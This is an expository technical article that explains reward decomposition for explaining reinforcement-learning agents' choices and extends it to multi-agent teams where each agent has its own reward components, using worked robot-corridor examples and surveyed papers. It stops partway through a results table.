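# Reward decomposition in multi-agent systems where each agent has its own reward components

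## How reward decomposition explains a single agent's choice

Reward decomposition is a method for explaining the decisions of software trained by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and training shifts its behaviour towards whatever brings more reward over time. Designers often calculate the reward from several smaller numbers. A delivery robot might earn points for each parcel delivered and lose points for using electricity and for collisions. Ordinary training adds these together, so the agent learns only about the total. Reward decomposition keeps them separate, so a person who asks why the robot turned left can see how many delivery, electricity and collision points it predicted for each direction.

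Researchers developed reward decomposition for single agents. A warehouse may have a dozen robots, each rewarded for a different job. How far the method can explain their choices depends on how it works for one robot.

### States, actions and values

Suppose robot A carries parcels around a warehouse. At every time step the robot is in some state $s$, which covers its position, battery charge, load and nearby obstacles. It takes an action $a$, such as entering a narrow corridor. The state then changes, partly by chance, and the robot receives a reward $R(s,a)$. The robot's policy, written $\pi$, is its rule for picking actions. States, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states make up a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single learning agent.

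An action's immediate reward is a poor guide to whether the action was sensible, because its consequences can arrive later. The agent therefore tries to maximise its return, the sum of all its future rewards, with later ones reduced by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as $10 \times 0.9^3 = 7.29$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect on average if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ from then on.

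If the corridor has an action value of 2.5 and the long way round has 1.0, the robot takes the corridor. These values explain the choice only by showing that the robot expects more reward from the corridor, an explanation that Erwig, Fern and colleagues rightly call trivial in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*. A single number for each route doesn't show whether the robot is saving time, saving power or ignoring a risk.

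### Why the values add up

Now suppose that the reward is a sum of named reward components, $R(s,a) = \sum_c R_c(s,a)$, where $c$ runs over delivery, energy, safety and so on. Each component has a value of its own. The component value $Q_c^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted amount of component $c$ alone, after action $a$ in state $s$, with the agent following $\pi$ afterwards. These component values add up exactly to the ordinary action value. The proof, which MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, write out line by line, is short:

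$$
\begin{aligned}
Q^\pi(s,a) &= \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_c R_c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_c \sum_t \gamma^t R_c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \\
&= \sum_c \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_c(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \sum_c Q_c^\pi(s,a)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line defines the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, called the action value. The second replaces the reward with the sum of its components, and the third changes the order of addition. The fourth uses linearity of expectation, the fact that the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, even when the quantities depend on one another. This step is therefore valid even though a robot in a hurry to deliver also collides more often.

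The proof requires two conditions. First, the components must add up to the reward. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because each component can be weighted and can be an arbitrarily complicated function of the state. Second, every component value must refer to the same policy, which is easier to overlook. For example, Robot A's delivery value is the amount of delivery it will achieve while also saving its battery and steering round people, not the amount it could achieve if delivery were its only job.

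The component values cannot be used to predict what robot A would do if safety counted double. Doubling the safety value gives the value of the robot's current behaviour under the new weights, but the robot would probably behave differently after retraining. MacGlashan and colleagues list this among the method's limitations, and also warn that the values are the agent's own estimates and may be wrong.

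### Comparing two actions

Comparing the component values for the corridor and the long way round helps explain the agent's choice. The figures below are invented, and they add components for wheel wear and for noise, which matters because the corridor runs past some offices.

| Reward component | Corridor | Long way round | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 10.0 | 7.0 | +3.0 |
| Energy | −2.0 | −4.0 | +2.0 |
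| Wear | −0.5 | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| Safety | −4.0 | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| Noise | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | 2.5 | 1.0 | +1.5 |

The last column, without its total, is the reward difference explanation, or RDX. For a chosen action $a_1$ and an alternative $a_2$ it consists of one number per component:

$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_c^\pi(s,a_1) - Q_c^\pi(s,a_2)$$

Positive numbers are advantages of the chosen action, and negative numbers are disadvantages. A bar chart of robot A's RDX shows that the robot accepts much more collision risk to deliver sooner and use less power.

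Taking differences matters because a large component can have little effect on the choice. Robot A expects 10 points of delivery from the corridor, but it would get 7 if it chose otherwise, so delivery favors the corridor by only 3 points. MacGlashan and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a component contributes a lot of value but hardly affects the decision because its value is nearly the same for every action.

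Five bars are easy to read and twenty are not. The minimal sufficient explanation, or MSX, cuts the chart down to the components that settle the matter. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, define it in two halves. The first half, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together. Add up the disadvantages to get

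$$d = \sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0} |\Delta_c|$$

and then collect advantages, largest first, until their sum exceeds $d$. For robot A, $d = 3.5 + 0.5 = 4.0$. Delivery alone gives 3.0, which falls short. Delivery and energy give 5.0, which is enough, so MSX⁺ contains those two and wear drops out.

The second half, MSX⁻, answers the natural follow-up: why does it take both? Remove the smallest member of MSX⁺ and add up what remains. This is the just-insufficient advantage,

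$$v = \sum_{c\,\in\,\mathrm{MSX}^+}\Delta_c \;-\; \min_{c\,\in\,\mathrm{MSX}^+}\Delta_c$$

and MSX⁻ is the smallest set of disadvantages whose total size exceeds $v$. Here $v = 5.0 - 2.0 = 3.0$, and safety, at 3.5, exceeds it without help. The finished explanation is that robot A took the corridor for the sake of delivery and energy, and that it needed both because of the safety cost. Noise was real but changed nothing.

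If every advantage is needed to outweigh the disadvantages, MSX⁺ is as long as the full list of advantages. If the chosen action has no disadvantages, both halves of the MSX are empty, and the agent expects that action to be at least as good as the alternative in every component. An MSX compares only two actions, so to show that the corridor beats every other route, robot A would need one comparison for each alternative, and the decisive components could differ between comparisons.

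### Where the method came from

Researchers were splitting rewards before they used the split for explanation. In 2003, Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars proposed building one agent from several sub-agents. According to *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (Bouton, Julian and colleagues, 2018), each sub-agent in their proposal handles one term of the reward, and an arbitrator picks the action with the highest sum of the sub-agents' values.

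*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) splits the reward into components to speed up learning. In one test, an agent gathers fruit from five of ten possible places on a ten-by-ten grid, and each place has its own reward component. The value of one piece of fruit depends on little besides the agent's position and whether that fruit is there, so a neural network can learn ten such values more easily than one value for the whole board. The split version learned markedly better than a standard method that used the same network, and a more elaborate version played the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man at above-human level. However, van Seijen and colleagues trained each component value towards its own best action, so the values no longer described the agent's actual behaviour, though this may not matter if the goal is a high score.

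Erwig and colleagues introduced the RDX and a first version of the MSX, which included only advantages, in 2018. They too used fruit on a grid, and added random lightning that ends the game. Their agent had nine reward components, one for each fruit location and one for lightning. In one state it preferred moving right to moving up, although moving right had disadvantages totaling 0.20. The advantages from three pieces of fruit totaled 0.22, which was enough to justify the move. When moving right was compared with moving left, a single piece of fruit with an advantage of 0.14 outweighed expected losses of about 0.12. Across all pairs of actions, one component was sufficient in the vast majority of cases. This is encouraging, though short explanations are easier to find on a small grid with fixed fruit.

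The learning method draws on earlier work by Russell and Zimdars, who divided a total reward among several learning agents under one central policy. If each of those agents is replaced with a reward component, the problem is identical to that of a single agent with a decomposed reward.

Juozapaitis and colleagues made the same substitution a year later with another multi-agent algorithm. They proved that, when a table can hold all the values, their version converges to the correct component values of the best policy. They also added the second half of the MSX and tested the method on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land gently. The MSX showed that, near the landing pad, the craft's decision whether to fire its main engine depended on two shaping rewards, which are extra points that a designer adds to guide learning. These rewarded low speed and closeness to the pad. The actual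 landing reward and crash penalty had little influence, although one would expect the risk of crashing to decide the choice. A designer would want to know this even if the craft always landed perfectly.

Separate values can also expose errors that a total would hide, such as a value with the wrong sign. Juozapaitis and colleagues examined an agent trained by the method of van Seijen and colleagues and found large positive values for components that contain only penalties. They traced the fault to the optimiser, the routine that adjusts the network during training.

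### Where it stands now

Reward decomposition has become the usual way to explain a choice by its rewards, though most work in the field explains choices by other means. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers published up to 2024. Of the 90 works that explain single actions, only ten do so through the reward the agent expects, and eight of those ten use reward decomposition. Across the whole field, only 55 of 238 works include user studies.

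The definitions have hardly changed since then. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026), a review for radio engineers, still presents the learning rule of Juozapaitis and colleagues together with the RDX and the MSX. A newer development is the use of a language model to split the reward, as in *TalkToAgent* (2025). The model receives the code of an existing reward function and a short description of the system, and returns code that outputs the components separately, along with a list of their names. A programmer can check automatically that the components add up to the original reward, but deciding whether a name such as "safety" fits its component takes judgement.

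Researchers also still split rewards to improve learning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, Terzolo and Sinha (2026) divide the reward for a long task by subtask when they train language-model agents, so that the steps that earned the reward get credit for it.

Most of this literature assumes a single agent, sometimes explicitly. The earlier *Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) reviews only single-agent techniques. Saulières lists one reward-based work, on cooperation between people and agents, whose explanations might carry over to teams of learning agents.

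### Adding a second robot

Robot B cleans the floors of the same warehouse. A Markov decision process for robot A can include robot B only as a part of the surroundings whose behavior is fixed. That fails once robot B is also learning, which is why Littman turned to a model from game theory in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994).

A Markov game has a set of states and a set of actions for each agent. At every step all the agents act, and their combined actions form the joint action $(a_1,\dots,a_n)$. The next state and each agent $i$'s reward, $R_i(s,a_1,\dots,a_n)$, depend on the current state $s$ and the joint action. Robot A's reward can therefore change because robot B acts differently, even if robot A's action stays the same.

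Each agent then has its own return, the discounted sum of its own future rewards. The team return is the sum of these returns over all agents. Definitions differ on which of the two an agent should maximise. Littman has each agent maximise its own return, and points out that often no single policy is then best, because a policy's success depends on what the other agents do. *An Efficient Approach for Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning Problems* (2025) instead calls a policy optimal when it maximises the collective reward of all agents. The two goals coincide when every agent has the same reward function, a special case known as a multi-agent Markov decision process. They also coincide when one agent's reward is always a positive multiple of the other's, which *Reducing Overestimation Bias in Multi-Agent Domains Using Double Centralized Critics* (2019) gives as the condition for a cooperative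 interaction. A parcel carrier and a floor cleaner fit neither case, since their goals differ and they only occasionally get in each other's way.

Many systems use centralised training for decentralised execution, which further complicates the explanation. The agents learn together, typically in a simulator, and then each acts alone on what it has observed. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that training may use information that will be unavailable during execution, including the other agents' policies. In the version that *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cybersecurity* (2025) describes, each agent has its own action value $Q_i$, which takes the actions of all agents as input, but the policy that chooses the agent's actions receives only local observations. The value that might explain robot A's turn into the corridor therefore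 depends on robot B's action, which robot A may not have known when it turned.

If the two robots had shared components, meaning one set of rewards paid to the team as a whole, the table above could serve for both with little change. The table is incomplete when the robots have individual components, which measure each robot's own task. Suppose that robot A's entry into the corridor forces robot B to wait outside, and robot B loses 2.0 points of cleaning as a result. None of robot A's five bars includes that loss. Robot A's own return is 1.5 higher if it takes the corridor, but the team return is 0.5 lower. Both figures are correct, but they support different accounts of whether robot A chose well. This raises the question of what has to change in learning, checking and explaining when reward components differ between agents.

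## Setting out which agent is rewarded for what

With one agent, a reward component needs only a name, such as delivery or energy, but with several agents, designers must also specify which agents receive it. They can give every component to the whole team, measure the same components separately for each agent, or give each agent its own list of components. This choice limits every later explanation, because nobody can recover a distinction from the learned values if the rewards never contained it.

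### Three ways to lay out the rewards

Shared components are the simplest arrangement, because every agent receives the same reward values. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a recent example from multi-objective reinforcement learning, a field that keeps rewards separate so that a person can decide how to weigh them. According to the survey *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019), a single team reward with a single set of team preferences was by far the most common case in the field's multi-agent work.

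A shared component can still be based on measurements of individuals. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (Iturria-Rivera, Gaigalas and colleagues, 2024) describes three agents trained to set data rates for three users of virtual reality, augmented reality and cloud gaming on one mobile network. Each user is scored separately on delay, data rate and the share of data packets that arrive. On the packet measure, a user who receives at least 99% scores 1, a user between 95% and 99% scores 0.5, and anyone below 95% scores 0. The team's reward is based on the lowest of the three users' scores, so if two users score 1 and the other scores 0.5, all three agents receive 0.5. This rule discourages the agents from neglecting any user, but an engineer who sees the 0.5 can't tell which user's packets went missing, and the lowest delay score may belong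 to a different user.

Agents that receive the same rewards may still value them differently. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) separates the reward an agent receives from its utility, meaning how much the agent values that reward. Two robots could both receive the team's delivery and energy rewards, but one might value mostly delivery and the other mostly energy. A single chart of the team's trade-off would then misrepresent the preferences of at least one robot.

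In the next arrangement, all agents have the same reward components, but each agent receives its own value for each one. *MOMAland* (Felten, Ucak and colleagues, 2024), a collection of test environments, includes a game in which agents gather coloured items on a grid, with one component per colour. In team mode, every agent earns points for anything the group collects. In individual mode, an agent earns points only for the items it collects, so the rewards form a matrix with a row for each agent and a column for each colour.

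The two modes can differ in the information they contain as well as in their labels. In another of these environments, tourists choose a section of beach and care about how crowded it is and how mixed the company is. Each tourist's individual reward is the score of their own section, while the team reward is the sum of all the sections' scores. Three tourists in one section each receive its score, but the team reward counts it once, so the individual rewards don't add up to the team reward. When Felten and colleagues ran experiments with 50 and 100 tourists learning independently, the group did better when trained on the team reward. A designer may therefore have a good reason to choose rewards that are harder to explain.

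Robots with different jobs need different lists. Write $C_i$ for the list of components that belong to agent $i$, and $\mathbf{a}$ for the joint action. Agent $i$'s reward is

$$r_i(s,\mathbf{a}) = \sum_{c \in C_i} r_{i,c}(s,\mathbf{a})$$

If every agent has the same list, this formula describes the individual mode of the item-gathering game. If every agent also receives the same amounts, it describes shared components. The label $i$ identifies the agent that receives the reward, but the amount depends on the joint action.

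Some systems mix these arrangements. In MOMAland's piston game, each agent is a piston in a row that moves a ball towards a wall. All the pistons receive a reward for the ball's progress, but only a piston under the ball receives the local reward. Adding up the pistons' rewards to get a team total therefore counts the ball's progress once per piston, which may not be what the designer wants.

### Two robots at a narrow corridor

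A small example shows how an explanation changes when agents have different lists of reward components. Robot A still carries parcels, but robot B now scans shelves to count stock instead of cleaning floors. They arrive together at a corridor wide enough for one. B enters if A waits and yields if A goes. Robot A has components for delivery and battery use, and robot B has components for scanning and delay. The component values below are invented.

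| Component value | A waits | A goes | Change if A waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: delivery | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| A: battery | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| A's own return | 4 | 7 | −3 |
| B: scanning | 9 | 3 | +6 |
| B: delay | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| B's own return | 8 | 1 | +7 |
| Team return | 12 | 8 | +4 |

Each column describes a joint action, even though only A appears in its heading. The "A goes" column would need different numbers if B refused to yield.

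Four component values are manageable, but fifty robots with five components each would have 250, so people will want to group them. There are two obvious ways to do this.

| Grouping | Entry | A waits | A goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| By type | Work (delivery and scanning) | 15 | 11 |
| By type | Cost (battery and delay) | −3 | −3 |
| By agent | Robot A | 4 | 7 |
| By agent | Robot B | 8 | 1 |

When rewards are grouped by type, waiting looks like an improvement with no downside, because the team gets 4 more points of work at the same cost. The totals don't show that A loses 3 points and B gains 7. They would be the same if A gained 7 and B lost 3.

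Grouping by type also takes some judgement. If all agents had the same component names, those names could serve as the columns. Here, somebody has to decide that delivering parcels and scanning shelves are both "work", and that a point for one is worth a point for the other.

The table groups rewards by agent, so it shows the conflict but not the reason for it. Robot A loses 3 points by waiting, which could come from late parcels, a drained battery or both. Operators would respond differently to each cause. For example, a bigger battery won't help much if most of the loss comes from late parcels.

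Felten and colleagues provide software for both kinds of grouping. One tool sums or averages each component over all the agents, so that a programmer can train the team as if it were a single agent. Another takes a weighted sum of each agent's components, giving one number per agent. Both tools group the rewards before training starts, so the agents learn values that are already grouped. A programmer who keeps the four values separate can produce either grouping afterwards by addition.

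### What the agent is trying to maximise

Which numbers explain A's choice depends on A's objective. If A maximises its own return, it goes, because 7 is more than 4. Robot B then loses 7 points, which B's operator would want to know, but that loss wasn't one of A's reasons. If A maximises the team return, it waits, because 12 is more than 8, and all four component values contribute to that decision.

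An agent can also fall between these two. Suppose A maximises its own return plus $w$ times B's return. It waits when

$$4 + 8w > 7 + w, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad w > \tfrac{3}{7} \approx 0.43$$

With $w = 0.5$, waiting is worth 8 to A and going is worth 7.5. A chart of A's reasons for waiting should show −2 for its own delivery, −1 for its own battery, +3 for B's scanning and +0.5 for B's delay, which add up to the margin of 0.5. If the chart showed B's gains without the weight $w$, the margin would appear to be 4, and the decision would look less close than it is.

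The threshold of 3/7 holds only for the values in the table, which could change if a designer retrained A with a different $w$.

A designer who wrote the reward knows $w$. Someone who can only watch the robots has to infer it. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, study this problem with almost the same formula. They assume that in a group of $n$ agents, agent $i$ maximises

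$$R_i = r_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq i} r_k$$

where $r_i$ is its own reward and $\lambda_i$ is its level of altruism. With two agents, $\lambda$ is the same as $w$. A value of 0 describes a selfish agent, 1 an agent that values the other's reward as much as its own, and −1 an agent that values harming the other as much as helping itself. In larger groups, $\lambda = 1$ gives the average of the others' rewards the same weight as the agent's own, and an agent maximises the team's total only when $\lambda = n-1$.

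A may wait for B because it is altruistic, or because its own reward makes it avoid narrow corridors when another robot is near. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that even an observer who already knows $\lambda$ can't fully determine the agents' own rewards from one group. An observer who sees each agent in two groups can work out both the rewards (up to a constant) and the altruism levels, provided that the partners affect the agent's surroundings in sufficiently different ways. An altruistic agent's incentives change with what its partner stands to gain, so no single adjustment to its own reward can imitate altruism in both groups.

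They tested this in a simulated kitchen with three mildly antisocial chefs, who work two at a time. With data from all three pairings, their method recovered the chefs' own rewards with an error of 0.016, where random guessing has an error of 1. With the same amount of data from a single pairing, the error was 0.225. They also used the inferred rewards to build artificial partners with a chosen level of altruism. When they used rewards inferred by an existing method from only one pairing, raising the intended altruism did not help the remaining chef and sometimes made things worse.

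The theory makes strong assumptions, including that agents know one another's rewards and care equally about everyone they meet, but it still applies to a practical problem in the warehouse. If A and B only meet each other, an explainer can observe only one pairing, so it should get $w$ from the reward code.

A designer can also make A considerate without any $w$, by adding a component to A's own list. If A loses more than 3 points for blocking another robot, it waits. Felten and colleagues include a traffic environment like this, in which 4,200 drivers choose among three routes. Each driver has two reward components, travel time and a toll that charges them for the delay they cause others. When only time counted, the drivers all crowded onto the same route and took 18 units of time on average. When the toll had at least half the weight, the average fell to 15, the best the group could achieve.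 The toll is one of the driver's own components, but it represents other people's time. Similarly, "A waited to avoid a blocking penalty" would be correct, but a reader would need to know why the penalty exists to understand it.

### Where the components come from

In the corridor example, the lists were already written. In practice, designers often start writing them from each agent's role. Takanobu, Liang and Huang (2020), in *Multi-Agent Task-Oriented Dialog Policy Learning with Role-Aware Reward Decomposition*, trained two agents to hold conversations about tasks such as booking a hotel. The user agent plays the customer and knows the goal, while the system agent can search the database. Each agent receives rewards for its own role as well as a global reward.

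| Who receives it | Component | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| System agent | Giving an empty reply | −5 |
| System agent | Answering a request late | −1 |
| System agent | Success, judged by what the user agent described | +20 or −5 |
| User agent | Sending an empty message | −5 |
| User agent | Asking for information before stating all requirements | −1 |
| User agent | Expressing all requirements and requests | +20 or −5 |
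| Both | Each turn of the conversation | −1 |
| Both | Completing one part of the goal | +5 |
| Both | Success, judged by the customer's actual goal | +20 or −5 |

Two of these components measure success, and their values can differ. If the user agent doesn't mention that the restaurant must be Italian, the system agent may do everything it was told and earn its 20 points while the real task fails. A chart with a bar labelled "task success" would be ambiguous unless it also showed which agent the reward belongs to.

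Each agent maximises its own role reward plus the global reward. The system agent therefore gives no weight to the user agent's role reward, and an explanation of its replies should leave that reward out. Takanobu and colleagues learn three values, one for each role and one for the global reward. These values show whether the system agent expects to do well in its role or in the common task, but they don't separate the penalty for late answers from the reward for success, because both go into the same value.

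This split was meant to improve training, and it seems to have helped. The two dialogue agents completed 70.1% of 1,000 test goals, compared with 66.6% for a version that learned one value from the sum of all the rewards. The beach tourists did better with a common reward, so separate rewards do not always train better agents. The dialogue agents also had a substantial common reward, which the tourists in individual mode lacked.

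Sometimes dividing a team's large task among its agents is part of the problem. A reward machine describes such a task as a diagram of stages, with events that move the team from one stage to the next and a reward for reaching the end. In one task from *Learning Symbolic Task Decompositions for Multi-Agent Teams* (Shah, Lauffer and colleagues, 2025), two of three robots must meet at headquarters, and then the team must visit a red and a yellow station. A program splits the diagram into a smaller one for each robot and keeps only splits in which finishing every part means finishing the whole task. Many splits pass this test, but some suit the building better than others, so the program picks ten candidates, tries them all during training, and increasingly selects those whose parts the robots complete successfully. In every environment tested, this method outperformed both a split chosen in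 advance and giving every robot the whole task.

Under this method, a robot's components can change from one training episode to the next, so an explanation has to state which split was used. The stations example also has a problem similar to the corridor's. Both stations are in a hazardous zone that can hold only one robot at a time. A robot that has reached the yellow station has finished its part and has no incentive to leave, even though it is keeping a teammate from the red one. Shah and colleagues solve this by letting every robot see the progress of the whole task and adding a small reward for completing it. When they removed this view, the team mostly failed.

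The small reward for the overall task also helps explain a robot's behavior. Once a robot has finished its own part, the value of that component is zero whatever the robot does next, so only the reward for the overall task can explain why it moves out of the way.

When a reward function already exists as code, a language model can split it into named parts, as *TalkToAgent* does. In the demonstration, one controller sets the voltage of two pumps, which feed four connected water tanks. The reward code contains three penalties: one for the wrong water level in each of the two lower tanks, and one for abrupt changes in voltage.

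Suppose an engineer gave each pump its own agent. The voltage penalty would be easy to divide between the agents because it is a sum of one squared change per pump, but the water levels would be harder because each pump affects both of the lower tanks. In the example that *TalkToAgent* analyses, pump 1 responded most to the error in tank 2, and pump 2 to the error in tank 1, so pairing each pump with the tank of the same number may be wrong. Splitting the code into terms doesn't assign the levels to agents, so the engineer would have to make them shared components or decide which agent is rewarded for which tank.

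## Learning a value for each agent and component

A reward list specifies each agent's rewards at a single step, but an explanation depends on comparing expected future rewards, which the agents have to learn from experience. The value $Q_{i,c}(s,\mathbf{a})$ is the expected discounted total of agent $i$'s component $c$ when the agents take joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ and all follow their policies afterwards. The two robots at the corridor need four such values for every joint action.

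### One step of learning

Suppose robot A waits and robot B enters the corridor. The learning program then does four things.

1. It records the state $s$, the joint action $\mathbf{a}$, the next state $s'$ and a separate reward $r_{i,c}$ for every agent and component.
2. It works out the next joint action $\mathbf{a}'$, meaning the one that the agents will take in $s'$ under their current policies.
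3. For every agent and component, it computes a target, $y_{i,c} = r_{i,c} + \gamma\, Q_{i,c}(s',\mathbf{a}')$.
4. It moves each old estimate part of the way towards its target:

$$Q_{i,c}(s,\mathbf{a}) \leftarrow Q_{i,c}(s,\mathbf{a}) + \alpha\,\big(y_{i,c} - Q_{i,c}(s,\mathbf{a})\big)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves toward the target. Suppose the program currently estimates B's scanning value at 7. B scans nothing during this step, so its scanning reward is 0. The estimate for the next step is 10, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The target is $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ the estimate rises to 8. With a neural network, the target is the same, but the program adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between the estimate and the target.

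A central controller that maximises the team return chooses the joint action $\mathbf{a}'$ with the largest sum of $Q_{i,c}$ over all agents and components. If each robot has its own policy, each policy picks an action from what its robot observes in $s'$, and $\mathbf{a}'$ combines those actions. Either way, every target has to use the same $\mathbf{a}'$. One agent's targets then add up to $r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(s',\mathbf{a}')$, the ordinary target for its own return, so the bars in a chart add up to the value they are supposed to explain.

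### The cost of separate maxima

Choosing the best next action separately for each component is a mistake. It is an easy one to make because ordinary Q-learning, the standard update for a single reward, takes a maximum over next actions, and a programmer could copy that maximum into every component. Suppose the robots have three possible next joint actions, which give two components the following rewards.

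| Next joint action | Component 1 | Component 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Y | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Z | 6 | 6 | 12 |

With separate maxima, component 1 learns from X and component 2 learns from Y. Each gets a value of 10, for a total of 20, although no joint action yields more than 12. Training both towards Z gives the correct values, 6 and 6. The overestimate can also change what the agents do. If they could get 15 points elsewhere, they would reject that option for an estimated 20 and get only 12. A chart of their reasons would show a value of 10 for each component.

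When the components belong to different robots, maximising each one separately assumes that the other robot gives way. Robot A can earn its 10 points for delivery only if the corridor is empty, and the same is true of robot B's 10 points for scanning. Z is the correct next action only if the robots will take it. If robot A maximises its own return and always reaches the corridor first, the next joint action is X, and the correct values are 10 for robot A and 0 for robot B.

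The problem has been known since Russell and Zimdars proposed their sub-agents in 2003. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2022) recounts that Russell and Zimdars found a counterexample in which separate Q-learning for each part of the reward led to a suboptimal policy. Fatemi and Tavakoli train every part towards the action with the highest combined value. They add that the value of a single part then has no meaning of its own, such as the expected return from that part's rewards. This is too pessimistic for the plain update above, because once the policies settle, each target describes one component's future reward under those policies, which is what a component value means. While the agents are still learning, the estimates do mix old and new behaviour. When joint actions tie, the component values also depend on which action the agents habitually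 take. For example, two joint actions that give (10, 2) and (2, 10) both total 12, but they lead to different component values.

Solving each agent's task in isolation leads to a similar error. Bouton and colleagues describe the resulting values as "selfish" estimates, and warn that adding them up can produce a tragedy of the commons when agents draw on the same resource. One of their test problems has several boats fishing over time. They keep the selfish values and train a neural network to predict a correction $\delta(s,a)$, so that

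$$Q(s,a) \approx \sum_i Q_i(s_i,a) + \delta(s,a)$$

The correction clearly improved decisions for both the boats and a car avoiding pedestrians. It would be hard to explain, though, because it applies to the total rather than to any one component. A chart would need an extra bar labelled "correction", which might be bigger than the bars with meaningful names.

### When a partner changes

Every $Q_{i,c}$ depends on all the agents' policies. Robot A's delivery value for entering the corridor was 8. Suppose 3 of those points come from later crossings where robot B yields again. If engineers retrain B to stop yielding, A can no longer expect those 3 points, even though A's policy, reward code and current action haven't changed. The value of waiting probably changes too, by a different amount, so the comparison between the two actions may change.

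Learning programs usually store past experience in a buffer and reuse it, which makes the problem worse. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Inverse Design in Photonic Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes the case in which each agent learns the team's reward from its own action alone. Each agent then cannot distinguish the other agents' actions from noise, and stored experience biases its estimates once the others change their behavior. A smaller buffer reduces the bias by discarding old experience sooner, but the method still isn't guaranteed to converge.

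Including the whole joint action as an input removes part of the difficulty. The reward and the next state depend only on $s$ and $\mathbf{a}$, so a stored record remains accurate after the policies change. The program only has to recompute $\mathbf{a}'$ from the current policies each time it reuses the record. This recomputation stops when training ends, so if engineers later replace B's policy, they need to hold both policies fixed and run the update again until the values settle. Otherwise A's explanations will still reflect B's old policy.

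Agents trained together can adapt closely to one another. In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two language-model agents to plan paths across a grid. One used tools, and the other checked the output and gave the final plan. The pair solved 96% of tasks when trained together, but 16% when trained separately and then combined. When the researchers swapped the roles of the two jointly trained policies, the pair solved 6%, mainly because the roles had become specialised. The 16% result is more relevant here, because those agents had learned their own jobs and lacked only experience with each other.

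### Networks and outputs

When there are only a few states, a program can store each component's values in a separate table. Larger problems need neural networks. The simplest design uses one network per component, which keeps errors in one from affecting the others, but memory and computation grow with the number of components. The usual alternative is a single network whose early layers are shared by all the components, with a separate output head for each value.

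Shared layers take less computation, but an adjustment that improves the delivery estimate may worsen the battery estimate. *Hierarchical Lead Critic based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses the same problem in systems where several critics (networks that estimate values) train one policy (which chooses actions). The critics' adjustments can conflict and destabilise training, and researchers have devised ways to remove the conflicting part of each one.

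If the joint action is an input, a team that shares one list of components $C$ needs $|C|$ outputs, and a team in which each agent $i$ has its own list $C_i$ needs $\sum_i |C_i|$.

| Team | Shared components | Individual components |
|---|---|---|
| 2 robots, 2 components each | 2 | 4 |
| 3 agents, 3 components each | 3 | 9 |
| 50 robots, 5 components each | 5 | 250 |

Many networks instead output a value for every possible action at once. Three agents with five actions each have $5^3 = 125$ joint actions, so three shared components would need 375 outputs, and nine individual ones would need 1,125. To reduce this number, designers often give each agent a network that covers only its own five actions, which takes $3 \times 3 \times 5 = 45$ outputs in total. The total is the same whether the components are shared or individual, so a network can have an output labelled "agent 2, delivery" even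 if nobody has measured agent 2's deliveries.

A coarser split suits teams that combine a common task with individual duties. In DE-MADDPG, the method that Sheikh and Bölöni (2020), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Combined Individual and Team Reward*, developed, all the agents share one global critic, and each agent also has a local critic. The global critic receives everyone's observations and actions and learns the future team reward. A local critic receives only its own agent's observation $o_i$ and action $a_i$, and learns that agent's future individual reward. Their targets are

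$$y_{\text{team}} = r_{\text{team}} + \gamma\, Q_{\text{team}}(s',a_1',\dots,a_n') \qquad y_i = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(o_i',a_i')$$

Slowly updated copies of the agents' policies supply the next actions in both formulas, so all the critics evaluate the same behaviour. To improve a policy, the program calculates how a small change in the agent's action would alter each of the two values, then adjusts the policy to increase their sum.

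Sheikh and Bölöni tested this on four simulated bodyguards who protect a VIP among ten bystanders. The team loses points when bystanders threaten the VIP, and a bodyguard loses a point for each step it spends too close to the VIP or too far away. The comparison method, MADDPG, gives each agent one critic for a weighted mixture of both rewards. These are the average totals in a simulated shopping mall, where a perfect score is 0.

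| Method | Team reward | Individual rewards |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG, rewards mixed | −7.59 | −1.44 |
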